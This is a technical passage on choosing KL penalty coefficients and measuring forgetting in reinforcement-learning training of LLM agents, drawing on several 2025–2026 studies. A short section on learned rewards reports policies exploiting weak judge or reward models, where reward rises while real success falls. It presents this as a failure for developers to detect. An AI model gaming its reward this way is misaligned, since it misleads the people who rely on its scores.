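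| β | Penalty if summed (20 nats) | Penalty if averaged (0.01 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.001 |

With a summed penalty and β = 0.1, an agent that always succeeds nets −1, which is worse than the 0 scored by a copy of the reference that always fails. With an averaged penalty, the same β subtracts only a thousandth of the reward for a success. A KL term in the loss behaves more like the averaged version, because each token's update balances that token's own log-ratio against the advantage.

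Real agents can drift much further than 20 nats. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models on several multi-turn tasks with β = 0.001. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, they compared the probabilities the trained model and the base model gave to the same trajectories. For the trained model's successful attempts, the log-ratio added up to about 228 nats. Individual actions were still typical of the base model, with an average negative log-probability under it of 12.2, against 10.3 for the base model's own actions. Small differences at each step, in the reasoning as well as the actions, add up over a long attempt.

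The figure of 228 nats probably overestimates the KL. The base model's successful attempts had an average log-ratio of 26 nats, which ordinary sampling could produce only if the base model succeeded less than once in about 200 billion attempts. The likely cause is that Zhu and colleagues sampled at a low temperature and discarded unlikely tokens, so the samples did not come from the exact policies whose probabilities they compared. Even so, a summed penalty on 228 nats would be 0.23 at β = 0.001, and at β = 0.01 it would exceed the reward for two successes.

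### A sweep from 0.001 to 1

*ARMOR*, published in July 2026, contains the most informative recent test of different coefficients. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL term. Training reward and response length kept rising, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked at step 140 and then fell. Training and validation used the same reward, a check of the final answer, so a difference in reward could not explain the fall. The team concluded that the model had learned solution patterns that worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

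They then returned to the step-140 checkpoint, made it the reference, and resumed training with four coefficients. They measured validation accuracy over 32 attempts at each question.

| β | Validation accuracy after resuming |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell at once |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly, then fell |
| 1 | Did not fall, but did not improve |

The main runs used k3 in the loss. Runs with k2, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient for each token, followed the same pattern. Performance deteriorated quickly when the team used the initial model as the reference instead of the best checkpoint.

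After 100 further steps, the team measured the KL in both directions. Raising β cut the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. This suggests that the models had lost some of the reference's ways of solving problems even when their reverse KL was low.

The team attributes the failures at ordinary coefficients to reverse KL penalizing the model only slightly for dropping a method, so the model can settle on a few shortcuts that the reference also used. At β = 1, by their account, the penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including useful ones, and the model stops exploring.

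The first explanation is incomplete, because k3 in the loss does penalise the actor for dropping the reference's habits, but only in contexts the actor reaches. If the actor stops beginning its solutions in a certain way, it no longer visits the contexts that follow, so the penalty cannot preserve the reference's behaviour there. This would explain why both estimators failed in the same way.

The test has limits. The coefficients increased tenfold at a time, so an untested value such as 0.3 might have allowed slow, steady improvement. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the team used it both to choose the checkpoint and to track the decline. Some decline was likely because the chosen checkpoint was the highest point of a noisy curve. The experiment also used single-turn mathematics, where no web pages or tool results can affect an attempt partway through.

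### Replacing the penalty with reference samples

To fix this, the team dropped the KL term and trained the actor on some of the reference model's attempts. In this method, which they call Anchor Rollout, the reference model attempts each question four times, and the team adds one correct attempt to the actor's group. They include only correct attempts because incorrect ones pushed the actor away from the reference and made training less stable.

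A second change, Mixed Optimization, computes the probability ratio for a mixture of the two policies, α × actor + (1 − α) × reference. This raises the limit that clipping places on a token with a positive advantage to

(1 + ε) π_old + ε ((1 − α)/α) π_ref

where ε is the clip setting and π_old is the policy that generated the data. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference. With ε = 0.28, ordinary clipping stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches about 0.0013. With α = 0.9375, the value used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit is about 0.011. The actor can therefore recover a method it has almost lost much faster.

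The team applied both changes, starting from the best checkpoint of each original run. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the extra training. QAE is a variant of the training method that computes advantages from reward quantiles. GPQA tests science, and MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge.

| Model and original method | Mathematics average | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
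| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

The reference samples kept training stable even when used alone, but training then reached a lower peak. With Mixed Optimization alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37% to over 40% and later collapsed. The gains with QAE were smaller, possibly because QAE gives about 80% of samples an advantage of zero, which can cancel the reference samples. Generating the extra attempts increased computation at the sampling stage by about 25%.

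The method also skips any question that the reference fails in all four attempts, which could make the actor's training steadier even without the reference samples. The ablations do not separate this effect from the effect of the samples. For a web agent, the reference would also have to repeat whole tasks, which takes far more resources than four attempts at a mathematics question.

### The case for β = 0

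DAPO dropped the KL term in 2025, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial distribution. Many later projects did the same. Without the term, training does not require running a reference model, and there is one less coefficient to tune. If an automatic check sets the reward, there is also no reward model that could become unreliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

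Agents can learn well without a KL penalty. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to browse live websites from screenshots, and left out the KL term to keep the training signal focused on the reward. SFT on 412 trajectories raised the model's average success on three web benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%, and RL then raised it to 68.4%. The chance of at least one success in four attempts exceeded 90% on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence against a severe loss of variety.

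A penalty towards a fixed reference may also miss the main causes of instability in agent training. In *RTPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute instability to three features of ordinary multi-turn training: the software may shorten the agent's history during generation but restore it for the update, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, and long attempts may finish only after shorter ones have changed the policy. RTPO compares alternative actions from the same point in a task and trains the last turn first. Its objective uses clipping and has no KL term. They report improvements of 21.5% over methods that assign credit to whole attempts and 10.8% over methods that assign it to turns.

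There are good objections to the case for β = 0. *ARMOR*'s original run had a verifiable reward and no KL term, and it still lost validation accuracy. Zhang and Ba needed a penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights, and Shah and colleagues found that β = 0.005 stabilised some runs on old data. OpenWebRL's success without a penalty doesn't show that one would have hurt, because Yang and colleagues' main ablations vary the length of attempts, the context, the SFT data and the judge, but never add a KL term. All three of the benchmarks test web browsing, so the results are little evidence of what else the agent may have forgotten.

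A weak penalty offers little protection, though. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, an agent trained with β = 0.001 writes a program, sees which tests it fails, and revises it over up to ten turns. During training, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. The agent became better at repairing mistakes but worse at getting a program right early. When allowed only a quarter of the turns, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 31.5% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, down from 42.8% before RL.

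*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao et al., 2025) also used β = 0.001 and had similarly uneven results. RL raised a 3-billion-parameter web agent's overall success rate from 20.0% to 33.9% and its success rate on GitLab from 16.7% to 53.3%, but its success rate on Reddit fell from 42.1% to 26.3%. The Reddit drop was from 8 to 5 successes in 19 tasks, so it could easily be noise, but the penalty clearly did not guarantee that the agent kept its earlier skills.

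The choice between 0 and 0.001 may therefore matter less than the debate suggests. When the penalty is in the loss, a coefficient this small matters mainly for rare tokens with extreme ratios, where an uncorrected k3 estimator can do more harm than good. For a verifiable reward, β = 0 is a reasonable starting point if the developer also tests held-out tasks and older abilities. If the developer needs the KL term to protect something, 0.001 may not be enough.

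### Settings in recent agent training

The table covers six agent-training projects. A dash means that the description of the method does not specify the setting.

| Work | Task | β | Estimator or placement | Reference | Reward | What the comparisons varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Web browsing from page text | 0.001 | In the loss | – | 0 or 1, set by rules | Starting policy and prompt format |
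| Zhu and colleagues | Programming, tool calls, databases and a grid puzzle | 0.001 | k3 | – | Final outcome | RL algorithm and number of turns |
| Sun and colleagues | Questions about a knowledge graph | 0.03 | k3, excluding tool output | SFT model | Answer, valid steps and evidence | Reward terms and training stages |
| Yang and colleagues | Web browsing from screenshots | 0 | None | None | Judge model and format check | Length of attempts, context, SFT data and judge |
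| Zhang and Ba | Questions answered with a search engine | 0.001 | Several, including Top-k | Moving average | Correct answer | Estimator and reference |
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics with tools | 0 | None | None | Correct answer | Learning-rate scaling; a separate run at β = 0.001 collapsed |

These projects used different models, tasks and rewards, so their success rates can't be used to rank the coefficients. Zhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because both used k3 and normalised advantages. By this comparison, Sun and colleagues' penalty was about thirty times stronger, and their agent still learned. RL raised its answer score on WikiWebQuestions, a set of real-world questions, from 60.0 to 66.4, and the share of supporting facts it retrieved from 70.6% to 78.3%. SFT had already taught their reference model to use the knowledge graph, so the agent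 could improve without moving as far as one that starts from a general-purpose model.

None of this shows that 0.03 was better than 0.001 for the same agent. Sun and colleagues' ablations remove reward terms but keep the coefficient fixed. Shah and colleagues compared coefficients and got better results with lower ones, but all their on-policy values were 0.05 or higher. WebRL is one of the few papers that vary the coefficient for a web agent, and it does so together with replayed experience.

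### When a model provides the reward

The evidence on learned rewards goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgments throughout training would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies to score well with the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

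Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested a KL penalty. At any given KL from the starting policy, it raised the score from the smaller model but made no measurable difference to the score from the large one. The penalty worked like early stopping, in that a penalised run that settled at 10 nats was about as good as an unpenalised run when it passed 10 nats. They warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings. Another reason for caution, from later theory, is that a small KL does not limit the damage when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed.

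More recent agent experiments suggest that the quality of the judge matters a great deal. OpenWebRL's tasks have no automatic check, so a judge model uses the task, the recent screenshots and the agent's answer to decide whether the agent succeeded. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without further training, the training reward was higher than with GPT-4.1, but success on the benchmark was much lower. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out attempts. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% success, compared with 68.4% for one trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

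All of these runs had β = 0, so a better judge prevented the exploitation without any KL term. The experiment does not show whether a penalty would have prevented exploitation in the run with the weak judge. Given Gao, Schulman and Hilton's result, it might only have slowed the decline.

In a related comparison, Sun and colleagues held β at 0.03 and rewarded their agent for retrieving the right facts, using either a direct software check or a score from a language model. The agent retrieved 78.3% of the supporting facts with the software check and 74.1% with the language model's score. Its answer score was also lower with the language model, at 65.0 instead of 66.4. Where part of a task can be checked exactly, using that check is a more direct improvement than adjusting β to compensate for an unreliable judge.

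### Finding a starting value

A developer can measure drift first and then derive β from it. A short run with β = 0 shows how far the agent has moved from the reference when held-out success stops improving. Suppose this is 20 nats per trajectory, and the developer will accept a total penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a success. For a summed penalty in the reward, β is 0.1/20, or 0.005. Two more runs, at a third and three times this value, will show whether the result is sensitive to β. Steps of a factor of three are less likely to miss a useful value than *ARMOR*'s steps of a factor of ten.

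This calculation doesn't work for a KL term in the loss, but the developer can log the size of the reward's gradient and the size of β times the KL gradient separately. If the second is a thousandth of the first, the penalty has almost no effect on a typical update. If the two are equal, much of the training goes toward keeping the model close to the reference.

The usual chart of reverse KL is not enough to detect the failure in *ARMOR*. To track forward KL as well, the developer can save a few hundred trajectories from the reference, with their log-probabilities, before training. At each evaluation, the actor scores these trajectories without generating new ones. The average drop in log-probability from the saved values estimates the forward KL. Reporting it per token as well as per trajectory keeps changes in length from being mistaken for changes in behaviour.

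Both models should also score the agent's tokens using the context the agent saw when it acted, even if that was a shortened history. Otherwise, the log-ratio includes the effect of the missing text, and the KL term penalises the agent for a difference that the software created.

Held-out success should come from a check or judge not used in training. It is also worth measuring at several turn limits, since Zhu and colleagues' agents looked better with a full budget and worse with a small one. The following patterns can help interpret the results.

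| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while held-out success falls | The penalty is too weak, or the training tasks are too narrow | Stop earlier, broaden the tasks or raise β |
| The judge's score rises while independent success falls | The agent is exploiting the judge | Improve the judge |
| Reverse KL stays low while forward KL climbs | The agent is dropping things that the reference did | Add successful reference trajectories |
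| Reward, held-out success and KL all stay flat | The penalty is too strong, or every attempt fails | Lower β, and check how many groups contain a success |
| Reward collapses within a few updates | The training data may be stale, or the software's probabilities may not match | Check the probability ratios before changing β |

A plateau doesn't always mean that β is too large. Yang and colleagues ran RL without a KL term from two starting models, one trained on 412 demonstrations and the other on 1,900. The model trained on 1,900 started relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the other. They suspect that heavier imitation made the policy harder to change or taught it habits that RL could not easily refine.

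### Changing β during training

Some developers want a strong constraint early, when the policy is fragile, and a weaker one later. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this kind of schedule for mathematics and programming in *Beyond Pairs*. Their main method learns from rankings of several responses to each prompt, and they added a KL term whose coefficient rises during a warm-up period and then decays to zero.

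Their results are weak evidence for the schedule. The added loss averages log π − log π_ref over the sampled tokens, which is the k1 estimator used directly as a loss. Unless the software corrects its gradient, this term does not pull the actor towards the reference at any point in the schedule. The method outperformed the alternatives on all three benchmarks, but its ranking loss also compares the actor with a reference and could work without the extra KL term.

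*ARMOR*'s experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base favour the opposite schedule, loose early and tight late, achieved by changing the reference instead of β. Replacing the reference with the current actor at every step allowed rapid gains at first but led to instability later. *ARMOR* got its best results by updating the reference this way for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing it. This schedule suits a run whose main problem is late over-optimisation, whereas a decaying β makes more sense for one that is unstable at the start.

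An adaptive controller adjusts β according to the measured KL. Ziegler and colleagues used one in their 2019 experiments:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 20 nats and the measured KL is 30, the relative error is 0.5. The controller limits this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the KL stays too high, β doubles after about 35 updates. The limit prevents one noisy measurement from changing the penalty abruptly, but it makes the controller slow to react to a sudden collapse.

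The controller's KL target needs as much thought as a fixed β. During part of OpenWebRL's training, the average attempt on one benchmark shrank from 10,900 tokens to 7,900. A fixed target for the whole trajectory would have allowed about 38% more drift per token. A per-token target avoids this but allows more total drift when attempts get longer. Neither version distinguishes useful drift from harmful drift, so the developer still has to choose the target by checking held-out success.

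### Varying the agent's inputs

When an agent overfits because its training conditions never change, a developer can regularise training by varying what the agent sees instead of penalising what it writes. BudgetMix, a method from Zhu and colleagues, varies the turn limit. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt tells the agent how many turns remain, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. BudgetMix leaves the reward and the KL coefficient of 0.001 unchanged.

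A short turn limit leaves the agent little room to fix mistakes, so it has to make good decisions early. A long one still lets it practise recovering from them. Across four tasks and three RL algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns and 5.3 points with half of them. With all the turns, it did about as well or slightly better.

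BudgetMix also repaired the loss that the KL term had failed to prevent. In the programming task, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with BudgetMix solved 45.5% of problems with a quarter of the turns, compared with 31.5% after ordinary GRPO and 42.8% before RL. With all the turns, the two training methods scored almost the same, at 66.8% and 66.5%. The average quality of individual steps stayed steady or improved slightly during training, although the reward still depended only on the final outcome. A shopping agent's developer could vary page layouts, stock levels or the wording of requests in the same way. This would help only with the kinds of variation included in training, and abilities unrelated to shopping would still need separate protection.

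## Measuring forgetting and finding out whether the KL term prevents it

Researchers have reported that a model's KL from its base model predicts how much it forgets, that training on the model's own attempts keeps this KL low, and that adding an explicit KL penalty reduces forgetting further. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence is weakest for the last.

### A fair test

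A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair test compares runs at the same level of success on the new task. Suppose a developer trains a shopping agent to book flights. With a KL penalty (β = 0.1), the agent books correctly 40% of the time and loses 1 point on its old shopping tasks. Without the penalty (β = 0), it reaches 70% and loses 5 points. This doesn't show that the penalty protects old skills, because the unpenalised run may also have lost only 1 point when it was at 40%. The developer should save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare those with equal booking success, ideally repeating the comparison across several learning rates and random seeds.

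The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the baseline. If training raises shopping success from 30% to 80% and later flight training cuts it to 70%, the agent is 10 points below its peak but still 40 points better than before training. The useful baseline for a skill learned during RL is the score just after the agent learned it, while for an ability the agent had from the start, such as coding, it is the base model's score.

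A change in how the model handles a prompt can look like forgetting, so testing with only one kind of prompt can mislead. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested one of their models on POPE, which measures whether a model claims to see objects that are not in a picture. The model scored 12.4 points below the base model when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but 5.4 points above it when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

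The developer should also measure the KL from the earlier policy on both new-task and old-task inputs, in both directions. These measurements, too, should be compared between runs with equal success rates. Suppose the earlier policy solves a task 5% of the time, and training changes only the balance between successes and failures. Raising success from 99% to 99.9% then increases the reverse KL only from 2.9 to 3.0 nats, but the forward KL from 4.2 to 6.4, because the forward KL keeps growing as the new policy makes the earlier policy's mistakes less often.

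### Does KL predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT on correct answers or GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL term. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models. The paper measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. It trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping earlier abilities. As the new skill improved, earlier abilities hardly changed with GRPO but declined with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

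To find out what predicts forgetting, the team needed many more runs than they could do with language models, so they built a toy task. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The team first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing together. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

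For each candidate predictor, they fitted a curve to predict forgetting and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the base model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL from the base model, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the weights | 0.34–0.58 |
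| Size of the change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

The team emphasises forward KL, but reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, so the results are weak grounds for preferring one direction. KL was clearly a better predictor than the size of the weight change, which many older methods try to limit. R² for forward KL was lower in the language-model experiments, at 0.71, which the team attributes to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

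The strongest evidence that KL is more than a by-product of forgetting comes from what the team calls the oracle test. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting policy, then trained on those labels with ordinary SFT. Suppose the base network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. For a picture of a 4, the oracle labels are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 with probability 0.2 each, and the KL from the base to reach them is 0.22 nats. Labelling every even digit "0" is just as accurate but requires a KL of 1.83 nats. (Both figures are reverse KLs, because the forward KL is infinite for a policy that never makes the base network's mistakes.)

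SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL, SFT on outputs from an RL-trained network caused the same amount, and SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more. In the toy task, then, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, and the choice between SFT and RL mattered mainly because it affected that distribution. The team did not run the oracle test on a language model, where nobody can list all the correct answers.

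*Retaining by Doing* found a less regular relationship between forward KL and forgetting. The team trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average drop in score across the other tasks, mathematics problems and two safety tests. They compared GRPO, SFT on a larger model's answers, and Self-SFT, which trains on the initial model's own correct answers. The table gives the forward KL in nats, followed by the points lost on other tasks, for the two smaller models.

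| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

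GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between Self-SFT and SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL values also can't be used to compare forgetting across tasks. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 nats and lost nothing, while Qwen trained with Self-SFT on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14 points.

Across all these results, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, but the R² of 0.71 in *RL's Razor* comes from a curve, so the two are not directly comparable. The 0.52 also pools three tasks with very different KL scales and runs with unequal success on the new task, and the team estimated each KL from only 100 examples. A developer can reasonably use KL to compare similar runs on one task, but a universal limit such as "stay below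 10 nats" has no support.

### Why training on the model's own attempts keeps KL low

SFT raises the probability of whatever is in the data, even text the model would almost never have written. RL can reinforce only what the actor samples, so it mostly shifts probability towards good answers that the actor already gives fairly often.

RL also differs from SFT in that it makes failed attempts less likely. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own current answers, *RL's Razor* compared four ways of training the chemistry model. They used either current answers or answers prepared in advance, each with and without training against failures. Both methods that used current answers reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL and less forgetting than the other two. Training against failures made little difference.

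The paper also gives a theoretical explanation for 0/1 rewards. Keeping only the successes among a policy's samples produces the filtered model described earlier. If the policy is repeatedly fitted to its own successes, training ends at the always-successful policy closest to the starting one, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that each fit is nearly exact, but ordinary RL takes single gradient steps. It also assumes that the policies belong to a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of neural networks.

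In the earlier calculation with three routes to the hiking boots, plain gradient steps made the two rarer routes much rarer, yet the resulting policy was only about 0.1 nats further from the reference than the closest policy with the same success rate. RL can therefore stay near the minimum KL without reaching it, and a low KL doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep rare methods.

Self-SFT is harder to reconcile with this account. Its data are correct answers sampled from the initial model, so they come from the filtered model and are as close to the base as successful data can be. The oracle test implies that Self-SFT should cause very little forgetting, but it caused a great deal. The KL figures suggest that this happened because the model moved far from the base even though its training data were close to it. On instruction following, the Llama model ended 52.4 nats from the base under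 Self-SFT and 2.6 under GRPO. Training repeatedly on a small, fixed set of answers probably made those answers far more likely than they are under the filtered model, whereas RL draws new samples as the policy changes.

A variant called Iterative-SFT supports this explanation. It generates new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts). On Qwen models, it caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT. This suggests that the data need to be recent but don't have to come from the latest version of the actor, which is encouraging for asynchronous training.

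Lai and colleagues instead attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to how it treats questions that the model can't yet answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on seven image-question datasets one after another. At the end, the SFT model averaged 54.0% over the seven tasks and had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its peak on each task. The GRPO model averaged 60.0% and had fallen 2.3 points. In their explanation, GRPO makes no reward-driven update when every attempt at a question gets the same reward, as happens when every attempt fails, while SFT still trains the model towards the given answer.

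Two results count against this explanation. Self-SFT also skips questions that the initial model never answers correctly, because it has no correct answers to train on, yet models trained with it still forgot. Lai and colleagues also removed such questions before training with GRPO. If pressure from questions beyond the model's ability were the main cause of forgetting, removing them should not have made it worse, but the average loss rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Selective updates may help, but the on-policy explanation fits more of the evidence.

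GRPO also learned less than SFT on some of the seven tasks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. GRPO could therefore have forgotten less partly because it changed the model less. Comparing runs at equal success avoids this problem.

### What happened without the explicit penalty

*RL's Razor* trained its language models without a KL term, so those runs show that RL can cause little forgetting without a penalty, but not whether adding one would reduce forgetting further.

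*Retaining by Doing* compared RL with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The two settings gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting for all models and tasks except Llama models trained on instruction following. The team concluded that the penalty was not the main reason RL caused little forgetting.

Lai and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing runs with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) to runs without one, but their results favour the penalty more than that conclusion suggests. Average accuracy on the seven training tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it. But training without the penalty was unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from the previous task's checkpoint. Counting only the attempts that eventually worked makes training without the penalty look more reliable than it was.

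The penalty also seems to have helped with abilities outside the training tasks, at least when the model reasoned before answering.

| Benchmark, with reasoning | Base model | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE (objects not in the picture) | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |

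When the models answered directly, the difference nearly vanished on MMLU-Pro and reversed on POPE, where the unpenalised model scored 87.6 and the penalised one 84.0. The penalty may have done more to keep the model's reasoning reliable on unfamiliar questions than to preserve its knowledge. Accuracy on the training tasks alone would not have shown the difference.

### Tasks on which RL forgets

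Even on-policy training may cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. *Retaining by Doing* includes a simulation in which a policy has one peak of probability for old knowledge and another that training can move to a new task. Minimising reverse KL to the target, as RL does, left the old peak almost intact when the new task was fairly close, but the policy began to forget when the task was further away.

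*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, published in July 2026, reports substantial forgetting in real models. The team argued that earlier studies used old datasets, which the models might already have seen, or tasks too similar to each other. They assembled five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, navigation, mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the base model did poorly and gave the correct answers a low probability.

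The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, which learned the tasks in that order. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of individual tokens.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL term | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL term | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
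| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

RL still forgot less than SFT, as in the earlier studies, but it forgot enough to matter. The model's final navigation score under unpenalised GRPO was 15.3%, below its score of 20.8% before any training.

The team concluded that the standard KL term does not reliably prevent forgetting. In this table, though, it cut forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 while barely reducing what the model learned. The final average was 3.7 points higher with the KL term, but 3.5 of those points came from navigation, which ended 17.5 points higher. The differences on the other four tasks nearly cancelled out. The team found no consistent gain in final accuracy across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the improvement at 4 billion may be partly luck.

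### Why KL on the new task may not protect old ones

A penalty computed on flight-booking pages hardly constrains what the agent does on shopping pages. Suppose training on flight booking cuts the agent's use of the size filter from 90% of shopping pages to 10%. The forward KL on those pages is then 1.76 nats, but the penalty is zero if the agent's behaviour on flight pages matches the reference.

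In full, the limit on forgetting that the *RL Forgets!* team proved is

| R_old(old policy) − R_old(actor) | ≤ B √( H D / 2 )

R_old is the average reward on the old task, B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average forward KL per token, KL(old policy || actor), measured on the old policy's responses to old-task prompts. H × D is the KL for the whole response. The limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, introduced earlier for faulty rewards.

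With a 0/1 reward and 1,000-token responses, D must stay below 0.00002 nats per token to guarantee a loss of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound is 224 points, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100. The bound is therefore too loose to predict how much a real agent will forget.

The need to measure KL on old tasks is compatible with the correlation in *RL's Razor*. Because tasks share weights, a run that changes a model greatly on new inputs will often change it on old inputs too. But in the language-model runs behind that correlation, no penalty was holding the KL down. A penalty can reduce KL on the new inputs without reducing it equally on the old ones, so a quantity that predicts forgetting well may be a poor one to penalise. (*RL Forgets!* describes *RL's Razor* as crediting GRPO's explicit KL penalty for the low forgetting, which is a mistake.)

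A direct solution is to compute the penalty on old prompts, but developers may not have kept them, and running the old policy on them takes time. The team therefore looked for a penalty on the weights that would have a similar effect. For small changes, the old-task KL is approximately

½ Σₖ Fₖ (change in weight k)²

where Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly weight k affects the old policy's probabilities. Computing Fₖ also requires old data. The team's method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), assumes instead that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most for it. After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved furthest to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the average absolute movement of the protected weights.

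The assumption has some theoretical support. With plain gradient steps, a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to Fₖ times a factor that depends on the rewards and on noise. If that factor is similar for most weights, ranking them by movement gives roughly the same order as ranking them by Fₖ. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step would weaken this relationship.

In the 4-billion-parameter test, CPO averaged 69.7% just after each task and 67.3% at the end, a loss of 2.4 points. It learned almost as much as GSPO and finished 11.4 points higher. Its KL on old tasks was much lower than GSPO's, as the theory predicts. On 11 measures of abilities outside the sequence, CPO averaged 64.3%, compared with 59.5% for the base model and 50.9% for GSPO. But its accuracy on RealworldQA, a test about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

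Choosing weights by their movement was essential. When the team protected the same number of weights at random, final accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as GSPO's. Penalising squared instead of absolute movement gave 57.4%. The team attributes this to the squared penalty letting many small changes accumulate. At the same coefficient, a squared penalty is also far weaker for tiny movements, so some of the difference may come from a weaker constraint.

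### Robot policies that barely forget

Robot policies gave almost the opposite result. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with β = 0 to train models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models on simulated tasks one at a time, with no data from earlier tasks and no protection against forgetting. They updated the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

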